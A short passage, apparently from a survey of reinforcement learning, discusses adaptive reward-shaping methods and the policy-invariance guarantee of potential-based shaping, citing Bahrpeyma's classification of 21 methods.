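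Choosing the shaping by its measured effect would address learning speed directly. Several of the 21 entries in Bahrpeyma's classification of methods that revise an added reward do this, but none of these has a proof that the optimal policies stay exactly the same. He presents this as a pattern in the works he reviewed, not as an impossibility. In principle, an agent could adjust a potential according to how well it learns with it, and keep the guarantee by adding only the potential's discounted changes to the reward.
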